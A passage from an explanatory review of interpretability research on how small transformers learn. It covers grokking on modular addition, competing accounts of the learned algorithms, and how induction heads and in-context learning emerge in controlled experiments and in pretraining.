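|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
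| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. The other two frequencies also give high scores to some wrong answers, but to different ones, so every wrong answer totals −0.5 when the three scores are added.

A larger modulus makes a single frequency much less useful. Modulo 113, the near misses at any one frequency score 0.998. The network would need large weights to make the right answer ten times as probable as one of them, because it would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500. The trained network relied on five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

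### Testing the explanation

A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, first revealed this structure. Only six frequencies had appreciable size in the embedding matrix, and later layers made significant use of five. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. These patterns suggest the rotation algorithm but don't establish that the answers depend on it, so Nanda and colleagues then replaced and removed parts of the computation.

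A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the network's own logits with this sum lowered the loss on held-out sums from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The unexplained 5 per cent therefore slightly increased the loss overall, which would be surprising if it came from a second method that handled sums the first got wrong. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except these five frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent.

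They also tested the MLP layer's output, where only ten directions should matter if the explanation is right, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Few explanations of a trained transformer have passed tests this demanding, though the network is tiny and performs only one task.

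### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could check how much it had relied on them at earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy stays flat. For restricted loss, they kept only the terms of the rotation algorithm in the logits and measured the loss. For excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. A memorised table is spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely damage it.

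For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was fitting the training sums without using the five frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to about 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the network was coming to depend on the rotation algorithm for sums it already got right. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, test loss suddenly dropped, and so did the total size of the weights. Nanda and colleagues call the three phases memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup.

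On this account, the network learns the rule gradually, over some 8,000 epochs, before test accuracy jumps. During that time, the memorised answers interfere with the rule on sums outside the training set. A researcher who tested the network at epoch 9,000 would have found poor accuracy on new sums and might have concluded that it had only memorised answers.

The progress measures can't give early warning of the transition, because computing them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no way to predict when it will happen.

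### Other algorithms for the same table

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some of them used a different procedure. They call the rotation algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The clock then has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which a network can do through its attention weights. A pizza network takes the midpoint of the two positions instead. That midpoint lies on the line at half the summed angle, on one side of the centre or the other, and a network can identify the line with absolute values, which the neurons of an MLP layer compute easily. The resulting score is:

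$$Q(c) = \big|\cos\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the score barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the factor is 0.62 at frequency 1, 0.22 at frequency 2 and 0.90 at frequency 3. The right answer gets a total score of 1.75 and the best wrong answers get 0.22. The right answer still wins, but the margin falls from 3.5 to about 1.5.

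Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a transformer whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant value. When they restricted that network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with its main circle alone and 91 per cent with three circles, as expected if each circle fails on different pairs of numbers. A standard transformer trained on the same task behaved like the clock algorithm and got every sum right with three circles. Which algorithm a network learned changed sharply as they varied its width and the strength of its attention, and some networks used neither.

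Both algorithms generalise, so this variety is not evidence that the networks rely on lookup. But as with the induction circuit, the task and the test score are not enough to identify which algorithm a network uses. The number of frequencies also varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks made only of an MLP layer use every available frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

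*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the embeddings of a network trained to multiply modulo a prime use only a few frequencies, as they do for addition, when the network is analysed in terms of exponents. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of a single base, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 3 is $3^1$ and 5 is $3^5$, so their product is $3^6$, which is 1. Earlier studies had found that such networks used all frequencies at once, and inferred that the algorithm was quite unlike the one for addition. The paper attributes this apparent disorder to the choice of Fourier transform, which might well have led someone to mistake the network for a lookup table. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that addition and multiplication are the same task for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols.

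Researchers have also disagreed about the algorithm that networks use for permutations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) generalises the rotation algorithm to any group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. In this account, the network represents each operation $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$ and multiplies the matrices of the two inputs. A candidate answer $c$ scores highest when multiplying this product by the inverse of $\rho(c)$ gives the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to Nanda's formula.

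Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, after reverse-engineering networks that had learned to combine permutations of five and six objects. They found circuits built on cosets, sets of permutations that share some feature. For example, if one permutation moves object 1 to place 3, and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 4, the combination moves object 1 to place 4. With five objects, this leaves only 24 of the 120 possible answers, and a few more such facts identify the correct one.

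The two accounts are hard to separate because their mathematics overlaps. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) shows how the matrix representations of permutations correspond to cosets. For example, the standard four-dimensional representation of the permutations of five objects has a set of five vectors, one for each object, that the permutations rearrange among themselves. Weights that fit one account will therefore often fit the other. On either account, the network computes its answers by a rule, but the dispute shows that a close fit to the weights may not be enough to identify the rule.

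### Why the general solution wins late

None of this explains why a network that already answers every training example correctly should change its method. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) base their explanation on two opposing effects in training. Once every training answer is right, the network can still reduce its loss by making its logits larger, which generally takes larger weights. Meanwhile, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If two circuits both fit the training data, training gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

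Grokking then needs three conditions. The network must have both a memorising and a generalising solution available, and the generalising one must be more efficient but slower to learn. To test whether these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which two fixed tables contribute to the answer with adjustable strengths. One table is correct on all inputs, the other only on the training set. With all three conditions, the general table's strength began to grow substantially around step 2,500, and that table then replaced the other. The general table never took over when they made it less efficient, and generalisation was not delayed when they let both strengths grow equally fast.

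Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store something for every new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a general rule handles new examples without storing anything more. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted two previously unreported effects and then found both. In the first, ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on a small enough subset of its data, and its test accuracy collapses. In the second, semi-grokking, the dataset is close to the critical size and the network generalises late but only partly, reaching 83 per cent test accuracy in the example they show.

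Ungrokking is the stronger of the two results because some rival accounts don't obviously explain it. On those accounts, a network drifts at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches the general one. It is not obvious why removing examples, without adding any new ones, would then make the network lose a rule that still gets every remaining example right. The theory is less complete on why the general circuit forms slowly, which is a starting assumption.

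The role of weight decay is also less settled than the theory might suggest. Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but Power's run on division generalised without weight decay. Other pressures towards simple solutions may have the same effect. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers or circuits. They suggest that it can occur wherever a search for solutions weighs complexity against error. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace it to a mismatch between the weight sizes that suit the training data and those that suit the test data. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks, which shows that the delay is not an unavoidable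 stage in learning a rule.

### Which frequencies, how long, and whether at all

Several studies from 2026 try to predict details that the efficiency theory leaves open. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how a network ends up with its particular frequencies, using two-layer networks without attention, mainly with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. They prove, for a simplified version of training, that the frequency that starts with the largest size and the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the rest. Each neuron therefore ends up with one frequency, and the 512 neurons together cover all 11 available.

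A single neuron gives a poor answer, because its output also depends on its phase, the point in the cycle where its wave starts. The trained neurons at each frequency have evenly spread phases, so most of the unwanted terms cancel. If each neuron squares its input, as in the theoretical part of the study, expanding the square and averaging over phases leaves:

$$\tfrac12\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) + \tfrac14\cos\big(w_k(2a-c)\big) + \tfrac14\cos\big(w_k(2b-c)\big)$$

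The last two terms favour the wrong answers $2a$ and $2b$. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with all three frequencies, the right answer scores 1.25, 6 and 3 ($2a$ and $2b$ modulo 7) score about 0.38, and the rest score −0.5. The network's rule has a built-in flaw, but it is harmless as long as the term favouring the right answer is larger.

He and colleagues assume that frequencies are the right way to describe the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive this from the training data. Changing one input by 1 shifts every answer by 1, and the patterns that keep their form under such shifts are waves. In their approximation, each frequency in a neuron therefore grows independently of the others and survives only if it starts strong enough to outgrow weight decay.

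They also trained networks with random labels on 10 per cent of the training sums, varying only the weight decay. Without weight decay, the network memorised both correct and random labels and got every test sum wrong. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it learned the rule and still reproduced nearly all the random labels, a result that resembles the mixture of rule and exceptions that Farné and colleagues solved exactly. At 0.0005 it kept the rule and forgot the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

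Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the length of the delay. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction of about $\eta\lambda$. The delay is then roughly the time needed to shrink from the large weights of the memorising solution to the small ones of the general solution:

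$$T_{\text{delay}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2}$$

Doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay. Over 293 runs, the inverse relation to weight decay explained 97 per cent of the variation in the delay, and the inverse relation to learning rate explained 92 per cent. Predictions for individual runs were much rougher, with an average error of 34.6 per cent. The derivation assumes that the network behaves almost linearly once it fits the data, but the paper's sufficient condition guarantees this only for networks far wider than the ones trained. The formula also cannot cover Power's run on division, which had zero weight decay, because it gives an infinite delay in that case.

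If large weights cause the delay, the delay should disappear when the network cannot use vector length. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) rescaled every vector in the residual stream to length 1 and also bounded the logits. On addition and multiplication modulo 113, training and test accuracy then rose together from the start. In a separate experiment, fixing the attention weights at equal values had the same effect. This second result is hard to reconcile with Yildirim's description of the pizza algorithm as heavy on memorisation, because Zhong and colleagues found that algorithm in networks with fixed attention. The length constraint can also block generalisation. With it, a network trained on permutations of five objects fitted the training data but did not generalise in any run.

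Most earlier mechanistic studies closely examined only a few trained networks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters in many separate runs and counted how often it reached 70 per cent accuracy on held-out examples. For $ab + cd$ modulo 10, none of five runs succeeded when the training set covered 10 per cent of the possible inputs, three of five succeeded at 20 per cent, and all five succeeded at 40 per cent. The task had looked beyond the model's capacity because every run in an earlier batch at 8 per cent had failed.

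Near the threshold, changing the number of processor threads reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 random seeds. This change only alters the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding errors. The overall success rate did not detectably change, but the reversals are a good reason to distrust conclusions from a single run. Ootani also found no circle in the embeddings of this model. The delays were short, with training accuracy only slightly ahead of test accuracy, so the study is better evidence about when small models generalise than about long delays.

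### From arithmetic tables to language

Even in arithmetic, the long delay is not universal. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that it weakens as the number of terms in the sum rises from two to five. This result does not show whether a similar delay occurs when models learn facts, or when real language models are trained.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Boshi Wang, Xiang Yue and colleagues trained transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from pairs of them. An equivalent with real facts would be concluding that a book's author was born in 1920 from who wrote the book and when that person was born. The models learned to combine facts in new pairs, but only after training continued long past the point where they fitted the training set. Even then, they failed to combine facts that had appeared in training only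 individually, never as part of a pair.

This happened because the model looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so the second fact had to be stored in the upper layers. If a fact never served as the second step during training, training did not push the model to store it there. The model had learned a real procedure for combining facts, but it could use only facts stored in the right layers. When the task was to compare two entities, such as which of two people is older, the model could look up both facts in parallel, and it did generalise to facts it had only seen alone.

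In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou claim that grokking also occurs in ordinary pretraining. They studied saved copies of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, and found that benchmark performance kept improving after the loss on related training data had levelled off. This happened at different times for different kinds of data. Over the same period, different texts began to take more similar routes through the model's expert sub-networks.

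This only loosely resembles Nanda's experiment. His network trained on the same 3,830 sums at each of 40,000 steps and fitted them almost perfectly, whereas OLMoE trained on most of its data about once. In a single pass, a level training loss doesn't mean the model has memorised the text, and later benchmark gains may come from later training data. Weight decay in pretraining is also commonly around 0.1, a tenth of Nanda's setting. The changes in routing don't show that a general circuit replaced a memorising one, whereas the ablations did show this for modular addition.

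Varma's theory suggests that pretraining should show little visible delay. Memorising a pattern with millions of varied examples is inefficient from early on, and in the small experiments the delay disappeared when data were plentiful. A missing delay is therefore no evidence that a language model has failed to learn rules. By the same reasoning, a pattern with only a handful of examples may stay below its critical size throughout training, so that memorising the examples remains more efficient than learning the rule.

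## Controlled experiments: using the context versus storing answers in the weights

A network that learns modular addition has to answer from its weights, because a prompt like "3 + 5" does not contain the answer. In ordinary text, the answer often appears earlier in the context. If a news report names a minister in its first line, a model can predict the name in the tenth line either by copying it or by recalling from its weights who holds the post. Researchers study which method a model uses by training small transformers on tasks that either method can solve. They then test the models on prompts where only one method works, or where the two methods give different answers.

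### One task, two solutions

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. In every training sequence, the model receives eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth drawing whose label it has to predict. A character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can store the label in its weights. In some sequences, which they call bursty, the ninth character also appears three times among the first eight, so the model can find a drawing of the same character and copy its label. A second character also appears three times, so choosing the most common label is not enough.

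One type of test prompt randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to two characters that never occurred in training, so the model can only get the answer from the context. Another uses familiar characters with their usual labels but leaves the queried character out of the first eight characters, so the model has to rely on its weights. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) includes a further test that gives a familiar item the wrong label in the prompt. The model's answer shows whether it copied the new label from the context or recalled the old one from its weights.

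### Which data favour the context

When Chan and colleagues included more bursty sequences in training, the models got better at labelling new characters from the context and worse at recalling labels from their weights. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Each character then appears less often, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because the models with 1,600 characters memorised labels much more slowly even when exposures per character were equal. In-context learning was also stronger when each character came in 20 different drawings instead of one. This variation makes it harder to match characters within the context, but it hampered memorising even more.

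When all characters were equally common, no model kept both abilities. Chan and colleagues then sampled from 12,800 characters, which they had made by rotating and flipping the drawings, using a Zipf distribution, in which the character of rank $x$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/x^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common characters make up about 29 per cent of all samples, while the one ranked 10,000th appears about once in 100,000. At this setting, one model could recall the labels of the ten most common characters and also learn new characters from the prompt, but it never memorised the rare ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, although the best exponent for keeping both abilities may differ under other training conditions.

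Feldman argued that a long tail of rare cases makes memorising worthwhile. In this experiment the tail encouraged copying instead, because 90 per cent of the training sequences were bursty and gave the label of a rare character in the prompt. The two results are compatible because Feldman's learner has no prompt to copy from.

Reddy reproduced these effects using random vectors instead of drawings and a much smaller network, which had two single-head attention layers and a classifier on top. He suggests that memorising and copying develop independently, at different speeds, until one brings the loss close to zero and leaves little for the other to improve. More classes slow memorising, while more matching items in the prompt speed up copying. With Zipf frequencies, the network memorises the common classes quickly, but learning to copy still reduces the loss on the many rare ones.

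Whether a network uses the context or its weights depends on more than the training data. Chan and colleagues never got in-context learning from recurrent networks of the same size as their transformers, trained on the same sequences. Reddy's network always eventually answered from its weights when some sequences lacked a matching item, because copying cannot solve those. Chan's transformers still relied on the context when a tenth of the sequences lacked a match, so the architecture or the length of training must also matter.

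### Why the loss drops suddenly

In Reddy's network, accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose at random among the labels in the prompt, which is more accurate than choosing at random among all 32 labels. The two layers formed an induction circuit when accuracy jumped.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* tests which parts of that circuit cause the jump. Its two-layer transformers see two labelled characters and then one of the two again, with labels that change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising labels is useless. The experimenters hold some of the circuit's internal values at their ideal setting from the first training step, which they call clamping, and let the network learn the rest. In the main series of runs, only one second-layer head was active:

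| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | How the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
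| First layer and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

The experimenters conclude that the network has to learn to write the previous token into the residual stream, match the current token against these stored tokens, and copy the label it finds to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy. Increasing the number of classes made matching take longer to learn but not copying, while increasing the number of labels made copying take longer but not matching.

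A product of three numbers shows how gradual learning can produce a sudden drop in loss. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $bc\,(1-abc)$, so $a$ barely moves while $b$ and $c$ are small. If all three start at 0.1, the loss takes about 8 units of time to fall by a quarter. In the next 1.4 units, it falls to about 7 per cent of its starting value. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, there is no plateau, and the loss halves every 0.35 units from the start.

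In the same experiments, several induction heads added their effects together, but this doesn't explain the jump, which also occurs with a single head. The full network got 98 per cent of the answers right with only the strongest of these heads, and also with only the other seven. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference, so ablating heads one at a time would have missed their contribution. The extra heads sped up training, since every network with only one of these heads learned the task later.

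### From token counts to pair counts

When the same token can have different successors, a model needs more than an induction head that copies one label. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains with two or three possible tokens. They drew new transition probabilities for every sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the prompt.

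Suppose the model has read A B A B A A B A and must give the probability that B comes next. During training, its predictions pass through three stages:

| Stage | Evidence used | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 1/2 |
| Token counts | 3 of the 8 tokens are B | about 3/8 |
| Pair counts | B followed 3 of the 4 earlier A's | 2/3 |

The last figure comes from the best estimate when all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance. If token $j$ has followed token $i$ on $c_{ij}$ of $N_i$ occasions, and there are $k$ possible tokens, the estimate is

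$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

which here is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2). Counting single tokens makes B look less likely than A, although in this chain B usually follows A.

By the end of training, the models had an induction circuit whose second layer attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. Averaging over these tokens gives the pair frequencies. Edelman and colleagues call this circuit a statistical induction head. Models with only one layer never reached this stage. When each token depended on the two before it, models with three heads per layer went through a further stage, while those with one head per layer stopped at pair frequencies.

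The intermediate solution seems to delay the final one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which token counts carried no information, the models skipped the long plateau and learned pair counts sooner, even when tested on the original chains. This is fairly direct evidence, though changing the data may also have made pair counts easier to learn for other reasons.

### Four solutions and two thresholds

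*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman's experiments assume unlimited data. Storing a chain doesn't help a model that never sees the same chain twice. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) instead drew a fixed set of $K$ chains with ten possible tokens. They trained two-layer transformers with MLP layers on sequences from these chains alone, then tested them on both these chains and new ones.

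A model can now store the transition probabilities of all $K$ chains and use the prompt to work out which chain it is reading. This is memorisation of an unusual kind, since the model can do it with sequences it has never seen. It also needs a shorter prompt than estimating the probabilities from scratch, but it fails on chains outside the training set. The model can base either method on single tokens or on pairs, which gives four solutions:

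| Solution | How the model predicts | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single tokens | From the token frequencies in the prompt | First layer spread over the prompt |
| Memorising, single tokens | Identifies the chain from token frequencies, then recalls its transitions | First layer spread over the prompt |
| Generalising, pairs | From the pair frequencies in the prompt | First layer on the previous token, second on tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one |
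| Memorising, pairs | Identifies the chain from pairs, then recalls its transitions | First layer on the previous token, second spread over the prompt |

To identify the solution, Gibson and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of an ideal statistician using each method. They also measured how widely each layer spread its attention and how strongly it attended to the positions an induction circuit needs. The two kinds of evidence agreed on where one solution replaced another.

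Every model began by predicting from token frequencies. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to identify the chain, at first from single tokens and gradually from pairs. Models trained on more than that many chains abruptly formed a statistical induction head and could handle new chains. In 64 training runs close to the threshold, each with a different random seed, the model either formed the head early or failed to form it within 50,000 steps.

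*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) attributes the change at the lower threshold to learning speeds, and two experiments by Gibson and colleagues support this. In one, they slowed the learning of previous-token attention without changing what the model could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. The model had as much room to store chains as before, so a limit on storage would not explain this result. In the other, they made memorising easier by supplying the chain's identity to the second MLP layer, and the threshold rose tenfold.

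Storage probably does set a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the model first generalises and later memorises, which lowers its training loss but makes it worse on new chains. The closer the number of chains is to 7,000, the longer the model takes to memorise them, and above that number it should generalise indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from this growing delay, and a separate extrapolation from the share of chains that models memorised gives about 5,000.

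Gibson and colleagues studied how the memorising circuit works by taking the second attention layer's output on a sequence generated by one chain and patching it into a run on a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. The patched output is a task vector, a summary of the prompt that determines which stored behaviour the later layer uses. The first MLP layer encodes each pair of neighbouring tokens, the second attention layer averages these codes to form the task vector, and the second MLP layer combines it with the current token to make the prediction.

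This layout can also generalise. In a simplified version, the network predicted new chains correctly when there were many training chains and the summary vector had at least 100 dimensions, one for each of the 10 × 10 transitions. It did this by reading the probabilities off the vector. Finding such a circuit in a trained model is therefore not enough to show that the model is recalling stored tasks. Showing this also requires testing the model on new tasks or examining what the vector encodes.

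Gibson and colleagues also suggest how an induction head starts to form when neither of its halves seems useful alone. In randomly drawn chains, the next token is slightly more likely than average to be the one that came just before the current token. Attending to the previous token therefore helps a little even before a second head can use its output. A similarly weak correlation favours matching, the other half. As their theory predicted, when they removed the short-range correlation from a simplified transformer's data, previous-token attention at first grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory becomes less accurate with more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings.

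### How in-context learning can fade

Between Gibson's two thresholds, a memorised solution replaces a general one, the reverse of what happens in grokking. Chan and colleagues had also noticed that some of their models relied less on the context as training continued. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens to the induction circuit in such a case.

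In one experiment, two-layer attention-only transformers were shown two labelled characters and had to label a new drawing of one of them. There were 12,800 characters in all, and their labels never changed. Early in training, the models copied the label paired with the matching character. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, they shifted to another method. By the end, they had learned which label belongs to which character, but could use this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the prompt. When the right label was in the prompt but attached to the wrong character, they still chose it over the other label 98.7 per cent of the time. When the right label was absent, they did little better than chance, so the standard test for answers stored in the weights, used alone, would not have revealed this knowledge.

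Singh and colleagues then combined layers from different points in the same training run. In models saved after the initial jump, swapping in the second layer from the end of training barely changed behaviour, so that layer was doing much the same job from then on. The first layer's heads did change, attending to their own position instead of the previous token. The old and new methods therefore share the second layer but compete for the first, where each needs a different attention pattern.

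Sharing helps explain why copying appears at all. When Singh and colleagues randomised the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the network struggled to learn. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a fully trained model that had stopped copying. That layer might have helped only because the model had copied earlier in training, so they repeated the test with second layers from a run in which copying had never been useful. Layers saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once a network had fully learned the method based on stored labels, training it on data that also allowed copying did not make copying appear.

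On this account, copying develops faster but does slightly worse in the end, because it has to match two different drawings of a character. Singh and colleagues predicted that copying would last if the matching drawing in the prompt were identical to the queried one, and in their experiments it did. In a larger model, with 12 layers and MLPs, copying still faded on the ordinary data, though more slowly, and with identical drawings it showed no sign of fading by the end of the run. This is good evidence for the explanation, although a finite run can't show that copying would last indefinitely.

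### From labelled images to language

In the image tasks, the prompt usually contains the right label, but a few-shot prompt about capital cities doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to infer the relation from the examples and then apply it. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) studies in-context meta-learning, in which a small model has to infer the task from its examples, and reports that circuits emerge in several phases.

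The image models also learn only from the label of the last drawing, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this difference from language, and also that a word's meaning depends on its context. The Markov chain experiments do involve prediction at every position, but they use at most ten kinds of token, and in most of them only neighbouring tokens matter. In text, the next word can depend at once on grammar, the topic, stored facts and a clause several sentences back. A language model may therefore combine several methods in a single prediction, while the small tasks separate them.

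The numbers also don't carry over to language models. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains come from one small architecture, and Gibson and colleagues found in their simplified model that the upper threshold rose steeply with the size of the summary vector. Singh's small models had labeled each character about 1,600 times by the time copying faded. Most people and places in a web corpus come up far less often, so if copying gives way to recall in a language model, it would probably do so first for common names and phrases.

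## Observation of pretraining: when attention heads specialise

In the experiments above, researchers chose the data so that a particular circuit would help. In ordinary pretraining, nobody decides which ability a model learns first. Researchers study this process by running the same tests on a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. They note when a head takes on a recognisable role.

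### The induction phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from models with a single layer to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they identified induction heads by running the model on a repeated string of random tokens, much as Elhage and colleagues had. They also required a head to raise the logit of the token it attended to. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

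Early in training, the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens differed by less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the loss at the 500th token fell to about 0.4 below the loss at the 50th. For the large models, this narrow window came 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training. With a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$). Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise falls ever more slowly, had a visible bump there. The ordinary one-layer model showed none of these changes.

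Average loss covers so many kinds of prediction that a single new skill, such as arithmetic, would barely affect it. A visible bump therefore suggests that many predictions changed at once. Olsson and colleagues illustrated these changes with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the window, the model got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a repeated phrase. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying whatever followed the current token last time would produce both effects.

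After the window, the gap stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. A constant gap may also hide a change of mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some induction heads later turn into function-vector heads, which drive most of the model's performance on few-shot tasks.

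### The evidence by model size

Timing alone can't show that induction heads cause the improvement, because anything else that formed during the same period could also have caused it. The models also saw the same text in the same order, except for a set of small models trained on a different dataset.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. An induction head normally needs an earlier layer to mark each token with its predecessor. They made this step unnecessary by letting each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before, in a proportion that the model learns through a parameter $\alpha$:

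$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here σ maps $\alpha$ to a number between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads across models and checkpoints. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing most other heads, one at a time, raised the in-context learning score, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for copying to get right. The compute needed for ablations grows faster than model size, and the paper includes none for its full-scale models.

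In the largest model, Olsson and colleagues instead looked for induction heads that do more than copy. One head that passed the random-token test also helped with translation between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose meaning comes next. Another sorted short phrases by their pattern. From "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern of month and animal, and much less to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems it put about 65 per cent of its attention on the right positions. These heads seem to apply the matching rule to categories as well as to identical tokens, but the researchers picked them as examples, so they don't show how common such heads are.

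Olsson and colleagues graded each argument for the claim that induction heads perform most in-context learning:

| Argument | Kind of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the ability appear together | Correlation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys shift both | Intervention in training | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads removes the ability | Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
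| Some heads match abstract patterns | Examples | None | None | Plausibility |
| The weights explain the copying | Mechanism | Weak | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones | Extrapolation | None | None | Analogy |

They have much better evidence for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something. They rate the evidence from both ablation and mechanism as strong in small models, and the evidence from mechanism as medium in large ones. The rival explanation they find most compelling is that the same period of training also produces other heads that combine information across layers. Larger models have room for more of these heads, which might account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

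### Predicting when induction heads form

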